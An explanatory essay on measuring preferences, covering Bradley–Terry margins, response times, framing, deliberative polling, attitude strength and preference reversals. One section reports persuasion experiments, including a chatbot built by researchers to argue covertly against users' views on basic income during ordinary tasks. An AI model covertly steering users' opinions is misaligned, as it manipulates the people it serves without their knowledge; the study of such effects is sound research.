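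For example, suppose a woman chooses each evening between a café and a bar. On six evenings in ten she finds the café better by 1 unit of utility, and on the other four she finds the bar better by 3. She goes to the café 60% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model would give the café a margin of 0.41 over the bar. But on average, the bar is better by 0.6 units per evening.

Response times can help if people decide faster when the difference they feel at that moment is larger. Let $p$ be the chance of choosing A, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of A choices and B choices that take no longer than $t$. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that the person's average utility for A is at least as high as for B if

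$$p\,F_A(t) \;\ge\; (1-p)\,F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

In words, whatever time limit we pick, the person has chosen A within it at least as often as B. To see why this works, let $D$ be the difference in utility at the moment of choice, positive when A is better. Its average can be written as

$$\text{average of } D = \int_0^\infty \big[P(D>z) - P(D<-z)\big]\,dz$$

A choice takes less than a given time when the difference, in either direction, is larger than some size $z$. If A leads at every time limit, the bracket is never negative, so the average isn't either. We don't need to know exactly how much faster people choose when the difference is larger, only that they do.

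The woman's choices don't meet this condition for either option. Her fastest decisions are all for the bar, but over all ten evenings she chooses the café more often. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which she prefers, whereas using the Bradley–Terry model would lead to a definite but wrong answer.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also showed how to compare the sizes of margins if we also assume that the noise is symmetric. Suppose someone chooses A over B 80% of the time. They choose B when the difference $D$ is below zero, which happens the other 20% of the time. Because the noise is symmetric, $D$ is more than twice the margin equally often. These are the fastest choices of A, and they make up a quarter of all A choices (20 out of 80). So the cutoff time for the fastest quarter of A choices corresponds to a difference of exactly twice the margin, and a shorter cutoff means a larger margin.

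In general, if an option is chosen with probability $p$, the method uses the fastest fraction $(1-p)/p$ of the choices in its favour. Unlike a comparison of flip rates, it still works if one question produces twice as much noise as another.

This method, however, requires a given difference in utility to produce the same response time in both questions. Choosing between two long documents takes longer than choosing between two drinks, even if the difference in utility is the same, so we would have to allow for reading time. We would also need many answers from the same person, or from people similar enough to treat as one. Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, use response times in surveys to infer the preferences of groups and to measure response biases. Some developers have begun to use response times in training reward models.

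Konovalov and Krajbich warn that their results may not extend to slower, more complicated decisions. Most decisions in their experiments took one to three seconds. A longer delay can be read as near-indifference or as careful thought. For example, a patient who takes a week to choose between surgery and radiation may have almost no preference between them, or may have spent the week reading about survival rates.

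## What happens when people hear the other side?

Framing effects usually shrink, and sometimes disappear, when people hear both sides of a question together. When they hear the two sides days apart, most people end up closer to the side they heard last.

In most framing experiments, each person sees only one version of the question. In 2004, Druckman used the disease problem and similar problems to compare three groups of participants. Some saw one version, some saw one and then the other, and some discussed the problem in a small group before choosing. Framing effects were much weaker, and often absent, among people who saw both versions and among those whose discussion group included people who had seen the other version. Discussion reduced the effects less when everyone in the group had seen the same version.

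Seeing both versions doesn't always remove the effect, since McKenzie and colleagues still found a 16-point gap among people who answered both.

### Strong and weak arguments

Political scientists mostly study the other kind of framing, in which the wording draws attention to different reasons. In a 2004 study, Sniderman and Theriault asked Americans whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a political rally. 85% were in favour when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, but only 45% were when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. The Bradley–Terry margin for allowing the rally fell from 1.73 to −0.20.

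People who heard both reasons gave answers that matched their broader political values more closely than the answers of people who heard only one. The same was true for a question about government spending on the poor. So a 40-point shift in a group's answers doesn't show that its members lack settled values. Many people care about both free speech and public order, and a question that mentions only one may keep them from thinking of the other, as Zaller and Feldman's theory would suggest.

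But two opposing arguments don't always cancel out. In 2007, Chong and Druckman reported experiments that varied the number and strength of arguments. One was about a proposal to limit a city's growth. They had asked a separate group beforehand which arguments were persuasive. The strong arguments were preserving open space, in favor of the limit, and the limit's economic cost, against it. The weak arguments were that the limit would build a closer community and that voters weren't competent to decide such a technical matter.

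When people read two strong arguments on opposite sides, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had read neither. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people read the weak one twice. A weak argument sometimes pushed people towards the other side.

Suppose a strong argument in favour adds 1.0 to a person's margin and a weak one against subtracts 0.2. Someone who was evenly divided then has a margin of 0.8 and will say yes 69% of the time. This person has heard both sides, but the answer still depends on which side found the stronger argument. An argument counts as strong here if other people found it convincing, even if it is false or irrelevant.

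### When the two sides arrive days apart

In real campaigns, people rarely hear both sides in one sitting. Chong and Druckman (2010) therefore separated the messages by days or weeks. In one of their experiments, Americans read arguments for and against the Patriot Act, a law that widened the government's surveillance powers to fight terrorism. Competing messages neutralised each other if people read them at the same time. If about ten days passed between them, most people gave more weight to the second, because the effect of the first had faded. In the belief-adjustment model, the last item also has an advantage, but not because people forget the earlier ones.

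Chong and Druckman asked some participants to judge, as they read, how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. These participants kept more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman found a similar pattern among people who were motivated to form strong opinions from the first message and then tended to defend those opinions against the other side.

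People who stick with the first message they heard have stronger attitudes, by the usual definition, than those who follow the latest one. But the researchers chose which message came first, and if they had reversed the order, many of the same people would presumably have defended the opposite opinion just as firmly. A person can therefore strongly resist arguments against an opinion they hold only because they heard that side first.

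### A weekend of deliberation

Deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, give people much more time to hear the other side. Organisers survey a representative sample, bring the participants together to learn about and discuss the issues, and then survey them again.

One of the largest, America in One Room, took place near Dallas in September 2019. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited just over 500 registered voters to represent the American electorate. They received briefing materials with arguments for and against proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Over a long weekend they discussed the proposals in small groups with trained moderators and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of more than 800 people stayed at home and answered the same survey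 questions.

The most partisan proposals tended to lose support within the party that had favoured them. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government-funded savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group's opinions changed little.

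About a year later, Fishkin and his colleagues surveyed both groups again. Attendees differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and in how they said they had voted. The researchers attributed this mainly to greater political engagement. The weekend seems to have had lasting effects, but voting differently doesn't show that people kept their new opinions on each proposal.

The control group lets us attribute the immediate changes to the weekend as a whole, but not to any particular part of it. One objection is that moderators can influence a discussion by choosing whom to call on and when to move on, even if they never give an opinion. Another is that briefing materials can contain equal numbers of arguments for each side and still be unbalanced if one side's arguments are stronger. The organisers had people from both parties review the materials, which should catch obvious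 bias but can't guarantee that each side's best case was included.

People may also go along with their group. In 2007, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie described an experiment with small groups from two cities in Colorado, one liberal and one conservative. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with people from their own city, the liberals mostly became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers.

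Those groups had no moderators or balanced briefings, and nearly everyone in them leaned the same way. Deliberative polls use mixed groups, don't ask them to reach agreement, and collect opinions privately. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn examined 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or regular tendency for small groups to become more uniform or more extreme. Fishkin has an interest in that result, but the analysis covered 2,601 combinations of group and issue, so a large and consistent effect would have been hard to miss. The analysis doesn't rule out pressure that affects all the groups alike, such as a wish to seem reasonable in front of political opponents.

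### Arguing with an AI system

AI chatbots let researchers run much larger tests of how well opinions resist argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to.

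The table shows how much further people moved towards the position than others who had chatted about a neutral topic.

| Who argued for the position | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight hours preparing.

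Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system. A few would probably have crossed the midpoint by chance. Still, that is a lot of people to change sides in a quarter of an hour, which might suggest that their original opinions were weak.

The follow-up complicates that conclusion. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some of the same people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. On average, people had mostly returned to their earlier opinions. A skilled opponent could easily shift those opinions, but they were quite stable over time.

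Outside experiments, people rarely sit through a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began covertly arguing against their users' opinions of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was meant to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. Eight weeks later, some users of the unmodified chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

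The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the shifts were 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The two groups heard very different amounts of argument, so the results don't show that people resist hidden arguments and give in to open ones. About 40% of people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, and the rest mostly heard a few passing remarks. If the chatbot affected only the 60% it reached, its effect on them would have been about 1.7 points (1 ÷ 0.6), still a small fraction of 21. People in the open group also gave their opinions immediately after the conversation, whereas many of the covert remarks were days or weeks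 old by the final survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results show how much such effects can fade.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, so the 21 points may overstate how much a conversation could shift opinions on a subject like abortion. Their main conclusion is that chatbots are very persuasive once a persuasive conversation is under way, but such conversations rarely happen naturally.

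### Learning and being persuaded

Suppose the lung-cancer patient cares only about being alive in five years. After surgery, 34 in 100 patients live that long, compared with 22 in 100 after radiation, so the patient firmly chooses surgery. Then the patient learns that half of their surgeon's patients die during the operation or soon after it, instead of one in ten. If those who survive the operation do as well afterwards as other surgical patients, about 19 in 100 will be alive after five years, so the patient switches to radiation.

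The patient's preference for surgery wasn't weak. Good evidence can reverse even a strong preference, and the patient's aim never changed. Ignoring the surgeon's record would have kept the preference more stable but lowered the patient's chance of surviving.

Suppose instead that the figure about the surgeon was false, and the patient believed it because a fluent speaker gave it along with thirty others. The patient's answer would change in the same way. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether the change depended on the reasons being good, or whether a skilful speaker could have produced it equally well with bad ones.

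If people are learning and can recognise good information, true claims should persuade them more than false ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to people feeling they had learned a lot.

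This result is worrying, but the researchers didn't assign true and false claims at random, so speakers who made more false claims may have differed in other ways. Listeners who can't check a claim during a conversation may reasonably take it on trust, as we do with most of what we know. They are responding to what looks like evidence, but their new opinion isn't a reliable guide to what they would prefer if they knew the facts.

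Another test keeps the content the same and changes the speaker. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to this when they made AI systems write replies as short and slow as the debaters'. The systems then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and they lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of conversations in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This suggests that the AI systems won mainly by supplying more information, or what looked like information, rather than through charm or eloquence.

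The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. In the study, the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation but were just as persuasive as the slowed-down AI systems, which made 12. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments or presenting them better. Researchers could test the effect of the speaker directly by giving the same arguments, in the same words, to speakers with different reputations. To test skill in presentation, they could give several speakers the same facts and let each make the case in their own way.

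Another useful test would have equally capable speakers argue both sides to the same person. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation made supporters of basic income less favourable to it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents more favourable by 0.22. People may have been learning, if each group had previously heard mostly its own side's reasons, or a good chatbot may be able to move almost anyone in either direction. Learning would be the better explanation if people who heard both cases ended up with much the same opinion regardless of which came first or which speaker was more skilful.

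Finally, researchers can tell people afterwards which claims were false. Someone who changed their mind because of those claims should change it back, as the patient would on learning that the surgeon's record was normal. If they keep the new opinion but can give no other reasons for it, something besides reasons is probably sustaining it.

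## Are strongly held views less affected by wording and order?

Changes in wording and order seem to affect people who feel strongly about an issue roughly as much as people who don't. Survey researchers long assumed otherwise. Payne, who published a guide to writing survey questions in 1951, thought that wording could sway people whose opinions hadn't settled, but that "if people feel strongly their replies should come out about the same".

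In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) found many statements that strongly held views are less affected by wording and order, but only three earlier tests, with mixed results. The assumption is reasonable because strong opinions tend to be more extreme, they come to mind more easily, and people are better at defending them against arguments, including any in the question itself.

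### Twenty-seven experiments

Krosnick and Schuman collected 27 experiments from telephone surveys of American adults between 1974 and 1984. In each one, a random half of the respondents heard one version of a question and the rest heard another. Everyone then answered a follow-up question about how strongly they felt, how certain they were, or how much the issue mattered to them when they voted for Congress. If strong views are less affected by how a question is asked, the two versions should produce more similar answers among people who hold such views.

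Changing the version shifted answers by about 13 percentage points on average. The table shows how much larger the shift was among people with weaker views. A negative number means it was larger among people with stronger views.

| What changed | Experiments | Extra effect among people with weaker views (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 4 | 2.8 |
| Order of the questions | 5 | 2.8 |
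| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | 2 | −10.0 |
| Adding a counterargument | 9 | −2.8 |
| "Agree or disagree?" instead of a choice between two statements | 4 | −5.4 |
| Offering a middle option | 3 | 17.2 |
| All experiments | 27 | −0.4 |

Four of the experiments included two follow-up questions, which gave 31 comparisons. Fifteen went in the expected direction and 16 the other way. The overall difference of −0.4 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero (*z* = 0.24). The margin of error is roughly 3 points either way, so strong views could still reduce the effects of wording and order a little on average, but not much.

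Offering a middle option is the one clear exception. One question asked whether the penalties for using marijuana should be "more strict, or less strict than they are now". When interviewers also offered "about the same as they are now", the share choosing it rose by 9.5 points among people who felt strongly and by 23.2 points among the rest. Krosnick and Schuman thought this was a special case because people without strong feelings often have moderate opinions, but few will suggest a middle option themselves. Without the three middle-option experiments, the count is 12 in the expected direction and 16 against.

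The first abortion experiment, in August 1979, seemed to confirm the old assumption that question order affects strongly held views less. People are less likely to support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they have just answered a question about a baby with a serious defect. The order of the questions changed support by 10.1 points among people who were very certain of their views and by 28.1 points among people who found the issue difficult. In three later repeats, the figures were 15.1 and 17.8 points, 7.6 and 12.1, and 25.0 and 22.0. None of these later differences between the two groups was statistically significant, and Krosnick and Schuman attributed the first result to chance. But two of the repeats leaned the same way as the original, so certainty may reduce the effect slightly.

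The order effect itself is very reliable, even though many people have firm opinions about abortion. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the experiment in 12 countries between 2013 and 2015. The effect appeared in nearly all of them, including the United States, where it was 10.2 points in the larger of two surveys. People with more education were no less susceptible.

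The experiments on "forbid" and "allow" contradicted the assumption more strongly. More Americans will refuse to *allow* public speeches against democracy than will agree to *forbid* them. In 1983, the choice of verb shifted answers by 17.0 points among people who were very certain and 18.9 among those who weren't. In 1984, with a follow-up question about strength of feeling, the shift was 21.7 points among people with strong feelings and almost zero among the others.

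When Krosnick and Schuman combined these two experiments with the ones on counterarguments and agree–disagree questions, the effects were significantly larger, by 4.5 points, among people with stronger views. This is weak evidence that caring about an issue makes people more susceptible, because the combination includes only the three types of experiment that happened to lean that way.

### Did the follow-up questions measure strength?

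The follow-up came after the main question, so the main question's wording might have influenced the answers to it. *Exploring the Valence-Framing Effect* reports that people can become more certain of a political position if they think of it as opposing one side instead of supporting the other. If "forbid" had a similar influence, the people who said they were very certain after one version would not be comparable with those who said so after the other.

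Krosnick and Schuman checked for this and found that the two versions usually produced much the same answers to the follow-up. They also asked some respondents one version in a first interview and the other several months later, and grouped them by how strongly they had felt the first time. The effect was 8.5 points among people with strong feelings and 7.6 among the rest in one comparison, 13.5 and 16.5 in a second, and 21.2 and 15.9 in a third. Again, none of the differences between the groups was significant.

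A single follow-up question may also be too crude a measure. Krosnick and Schuman replied that a crude measure should give weak results that are mostly in the right direction, whereas their results went in both directions. That reply isn't entirely convincing, because a typical experiment divided about 700 respondents into four groups. With so few people, a true difference of 3 points would appear reversed about a third of the time.

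A better defence is that similar follow-up questions predict other things, such as whether people resist a persuasive message and whether they give the same answer months later. So they probably measure something real about an opinion, but that quality doesn't make answers much less sensitive to a change in the question.

### Why a large shift doesn't imply a small margin

It can also be misleading to compare effects in percentage points, as Krosnick and Schuman's data on oil supplies show. Interviewers asked whether America's oil would run out in about 15 years or whether there would still be plenty in 25. This was a question about belief, not preference, but the arithmetic is the same. As often happens over the telephone, each option did better when it came last:

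| Respondents | "Run out" when first | "Run out" when last | Shift in points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 7.8% | 16.7% | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Not very certain | 28.7% | 47.0% | 18.3 | 0.79 |

Uncertain people's answers shifted twice as much as certain people's in percentage points, but slightly less in log-odds. The measures differ because most of the certain group agreed that there would be plenty of oil, and the same shift in log-odds changes fewer answers when a group is nearly unanimous.

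The same thing happens in a random utility model. Let $m$ be a person's margin for option A over option B, and suppose that one frame adds $f$ to the margin while the other subtracts $f$. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+f)}} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m-f)}}$$

depending on the frame. The shift between frames is the first of these minus the second, which simplifies to

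$$\text{shift} = \frac{\sinh f}{\cosh m + \cosh f}$$

The hyperbolic cosine, $\cosh m$, is smallest when $m$ is zero and grows as the margin increases in either direction, so a larger margin means a smaller shift for a given push. With $f = 0.5$, a person whose margin is 0.2 chooses A 67% of the time in one frame and 43% in the other, a shift of 24 points. A person whose margin is 2 shifts by 11 points, from about 92% to 82%.

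So far this supports inferring a weak preference from a large shift, but the shift also depends on $f$. If $f$ is 1 instead of 0.5, a person with a margin of about 1.9 will also shift by 24 points, from 95% to 70%. With no push either way, that person chooses A 87% of the time, compared with 55% for the person whose margin is 0.2. A large shift is therefore evidence of a small margin only if we know how strong the frame's push was.

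We can calculate both numbers from how often the same person chooses A in each frame. The margin is the average of the two log-odds, and the push is half the difference between them. If we treat each group in the oil experiment as one person, the certain group had a margin of 2.04 in favour of "plenty" and the uncertain group had a margin of 0.52. The push was almost the same for both, at 0.43 and 0.40.

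But a group's average can look like a weak preference even when its members have strong ones. Suppose half of a group supports a law with a margin of 2 and the other half opposes it with a margin of 2. One frame pushes everyone 0.5 toward support, and the other pushes everyone 0.5 toward opposition. Support will be 55% in the first frame and 45% in the second. If we treated the group as one person, we would infer a margin of 0 and a push of only 0.2. To estimate an individual's margin, we need repeated answers from that person or other information about how opinions vary within the group.

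The formula doesn't include importance, so a large shift isn't evidence that the person doesn't care. For example, every choice in the kidney studies was about which patient should get a kidney, so the stakes hardly varied, but people were still less consistent when the margin was small.

This makes Krosnick and Schuman's overall result more surprising. They combined the experiments in percentage points. If strong views are usually more extreme, people who hold them should have larger margins and shift by fewer points, as long as the question pushes everyone equally hard. People with strong views did not shift by fewer points, so either the follow-up questions were a poor guide to the size of the margin, or the original questions pushed people harder when they cared more.

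### When caring more increases the effect

Caring about something can make people more sensitive to a question's wording, if the wording reminds them of what they value. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans said that a person who wanted to make a speech against religion "should be allowed to speak". When the question asked about allowing the person "the freedom to speak", 71.7% agreed.

Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. Adding "freedom" increased support by about 3 to 8 points in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. It had no clear effect in France, the United Kingdom or the four Nordic countries in the study. In the eight countries with survey data on values, the effect was larger where people attached more importance to being free.

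Their explanation is that the word affects only people who value freedom. In the model, $f$ is close to zero for everyone else. If so, people changed their answers *because* they had a strong value that the other version didn't bring to mind, which is the opposite of the usual inference. The evidence is fairly thin, because it comes from comparing the averages of eight countries that differ in many other ways. Silber and colleagues didn't test whether the individuals who valued freedom most were the ones who changed their answers. A person may also value freedom highly without caring much about speeches against religion.

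Support was already between 79% and 94% without the word "freedom", which left little room for it to rise. In one of the American surveys, adding the word raised support by only 2.1 points, from 93.7% to 95.8%, compared with 5.9 points in 1974. But the shift in log-odds was larger, 0.43 against 0.28, so the smaller rise in percentage points does not by itself show that the word had lost most of its influence.

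### Better measures of strength

Later studies measured strength more carefully and got mixed results. In *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998) measured the strength of people's attitudes in several ways, then tested three weeks later how earlier questions affected their answers. People with weak attitudes showed a significantly larger effect on one of the two issues. A second experiment, which measured strength by how closely an attitude was connected to the person's other attitudes, had a similar result. In a third, strong attitudes reduced the effect when the researchers measured strength with several questions covering different attributes, but not when they used just one question.

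This suggests that Krosnick and Schuman's single follow-up question was too crude. But Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, also combined several measures, including how quickly people answered and how extreme their attitudes were, and the combined measure didn't reliably predict who would be susceptible. Individual attributes predicted susceptibility to particular effects, but no attribute predicted susceptibility to all of them.

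One likely reason for the disagreement is that Lavine and colleagues studied only the effects of earlier questions, while Bassili and Krosnick studied several kinds of effect. An earlier question can bring certain considerations to mind. On Tourangeau and Rasinski's account, people with a well-formed view can recall their verdict without reviewing the considerations behind it, so a strong attitude should make them less susceptible to this effect. It is less obvious why a strong attitude would help someone keep track of two long options read over the telephone. Holbrook and colleagues' results suggest that this depends more on how difficult the question is and how well the person follows it.

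The difference between "forbid" and "allow" seems to arise at yet another stage, when people turn their attitudes into answers. According to *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry*, people with similar attitudes give different answers depending on the verb. For example, someone who mildly dislikes speeches against democracy may feel that "forbid" is too harsh and "allow" too approving, and say no to both. Caring more about the subject wouldn't settle which answer fits a mild dislike, but a more extreme attitude might, since someone who can't stand such speeches will readily forbid them.

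Some evidence fits this distinction between extremity and importance. In 1986, Hippler and Schwarz asked about using salt to melt snow on streets, and found that answers to the "forbid" and "allow" wordings differed mainly among people who said they were indifferent. Indifference is closer to having a small margin than to finding the matter unimportant. Hippler and Schwarz warned, however, that their method might have produced the result.

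A more recent test used a voting advice application, a website that compares users' opinions with the positions of political parties. *Attitude strength as an explanation for wording effects in political opinion questions* (2017) reports that positive and negative versions of 14 questions got slightly different answers. Users who were more interested in politics were affected by the wording as much as other users. More politically sophisticated users were less affected, and the most sophisticated showed no effect.

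The researchers took this as support for the view that strong attitudes protect people from wording effects. But sophistication is more about understanding politics than caring about it, and interest, which is closer to caring, made no difference. The result fits at least as well with the idea that people who understand a question are less likely to be confused by its wording.

"Strength" covers several separate attributes, which makes the mixed results less puzzling. Even two measures of one attribute can disagree. Miller and Peterson (2004) report in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength* that how much people think they know about a subject is almost uncorrelated with how much they actually know.

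Certainty can also rise when the reasons behind an attitude haven't changed. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which students read arguments for a new university internet policy and then took a very easy or very hard quiz. The experimenters told them that their score showed how much they had thought about the arguments. Students who took the easy quiz became more certain of their opinions and more willing to act on them, although they hadn't thought any harder than the others. Some people who say they are very certain may therefore still change their answers when the wording of a question changes.

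### Certain people with mixed feelings

Certainty doesn't always go with stable answers, even when the question stays the same. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020) analysed a survey in which registered voters in Florida said whether they were "pro-choice or pro-life" on abortion, first in early 1999 and again that June. A quarter of the 418 people gave a different answer the second time. Most of them moved to or from a neutral answer or "don't know", but 41 people, about a tenth of the total, switched sides.

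The voters had also said how certain they were and whether they had mixed feelings about abortion. More certain voters gave more stable answers only if their feelings weren't very mixed. Luttrell and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in students' attitudes to organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney. Among students with very mixed attitudes, those who were more certain changed more.

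Luttrell and colleagues suggest that certainty leads people to trust whatever comes to mind. This makes their answers more consistent if the same side of an issue always comes to mind. If different sides come to mind on different days, they will answer firmly each time but not always the same way. Zaller and Feldman's teacher, who emphatically favoured more government spending in May and wanted it cut in June, may be an example. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposed that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, and doesn't necessarily make the attitude stronger.

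Whether people see an attitude as a moral matter may be a better guide to how well it resists change. Luttrell and Togans (2021) describe earlier research in which people were less likely to give in to group pressure or persuasive arguments the more they saw an attitude as moral. This moral basis still predicted an attitude's strength after researchers controlled for its other attributes. But an attitude that resists argument can still shift with how the question is asked. Professional ethicists presumably see killing one person to save five as a moral matter, yet the order in which the trolley cases were presented affected how they judged it.

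## What can an unstable answer mean besides a weak preference?

A person whose answers keep changing may have no view, may have misread the question, or may be forming a new preference each time they answer. Their values may not rank the options, or some may strongly favor one option while others strongly favor another. Any of these can produce the same pattern of choices as a weak preference, so telling them apart takes a further question or experiment.

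### No view, or a misread question

In 1980, Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of people in a Cincinnati survey gave an opinion on the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. Answers like these are non-attitudes of the kind Converse suspected. Researchers can test for them by letting people say they have no view, but some people with a slight preference will also choose that option to save themselves effort. A second test is to ask about related matters, because even a slight preference should fit with some of a person's other opinions, while a non-attitude should predict very little about them.

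People who misread a question may have a firm preference about something slightly different, in which case their answers should change once somebody points out the mistake. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate how lean ground beef was when it was described as "85% lean" and again when it was described as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed them both descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and let them revise their ratings. Only 15% of participants did. So misreading probably explains at most a third of the differences, and many of the others may reflect what people inferred from the choice of words.

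### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

When people construct a preference while answering, how they are asked can affect the preference they construct. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. They used pairs of bets in which one bet gave a good chance of a modest prize (the safer bet) and the other gave a small chance of a large prize (the long shot). Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and few did the opposite.

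This troubled economists, who assume that people will pay more for whatever they prefer. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott described experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected the reversals to shrink or vanish with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but the reversals persisted.

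Random variation might still have produced some of these reversals, since each person usually made each choice only once. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) therefore had 184 participants repeat every task. Participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and various guaranteed sums, which gives an indirect estimate of what each bet was worth to them. They stated the value of each bet four times by moving a slider, and a chance of real payment rewarded accurate answers.

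| | Safer bet: 80% chance of £12 | Long shot: 25% chance of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | £9.60 | £12.50 |
| Average value inferred from choices against certain sums | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average value people stated | £8.87 | £18.32 |

Of the 184 people, 117 chose the safer bet more often but stated a higher value for the long shot. Only one person did the reverse. Of those 117 people, 102 chose the safer bet all eight times. Someone with a 75% chance of choosing it each time would do that only 10% of the time, so most of these people must have had a very consistent tendency to choose it. And 85 of the 102 valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

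The stated values were also consistent with each other. People who put a high value on this long shot also put a high value on a similar one, with a correlation of 0.92. But their stated values had a correlation of only 0.17 with the values inferred from their choices. When Loomes and Pogrebna used the inferred values instead of the stated ones, the number of people with a reversal fell from 118 to 13. So the inconsistency was almost entirely between choosing and pricing. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the choices would give the safer bet a large margin for most of these people, even though they clearly priced the long shot higher.

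Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that a question about money draws attention to the prize. People start from £50 and adjust downwards for the risk of getting nothing, but not by enough. When they choose, they think more about their chance of winning something. This fits the large overvaluation of the long shot and the slight overvaluation of the safer bet, where people would start from only £12. It doesn't fit the low correlation, just 0.28, between the values people stated for the two bets. If each person simply adjusted too little by some personal amount, those who stated high values for one bet should have done so for the other.

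Some participants probably misunderstood the pricing task. Seven of them always stated the full prize as the value of each bet, as if they would turn down £49 for a one-in-four chance of £50. These seven people can't account for the 117 reversals, but their answers never varied, so perfect stability doesn't rule out a misreading.

Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether reduced the reversals in 1996. In some experiments where people repeated the tasks and saw the results, the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally often, as we would expect from random variation. This suggests that practice can replace a constructed answer with a steadier one, at least for small bets.

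### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

A measured preference can also look stable even though it began by accident. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students wrote whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases.

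Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They apparently knew which they liked better but had only a vague idea of what either was worth to them.

Perhaps the students didn't know enough about the products and took the number as a hint, though they could see where it came from. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant noise to 132 participants through headphones. They then asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants next named the payment they would need to hear the noise for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents and the 50-cent group for 60 cents, although everyone already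 knew how annoying the noise was.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay something between $5 and $30 for an average bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If she is asked whether she would pay $25, she could reasonably say yes or no for either bottle. But once she has agreed to pay $25 for the average wine, she has to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers are orderly because she remembers the first one, even though it was arbitrary.

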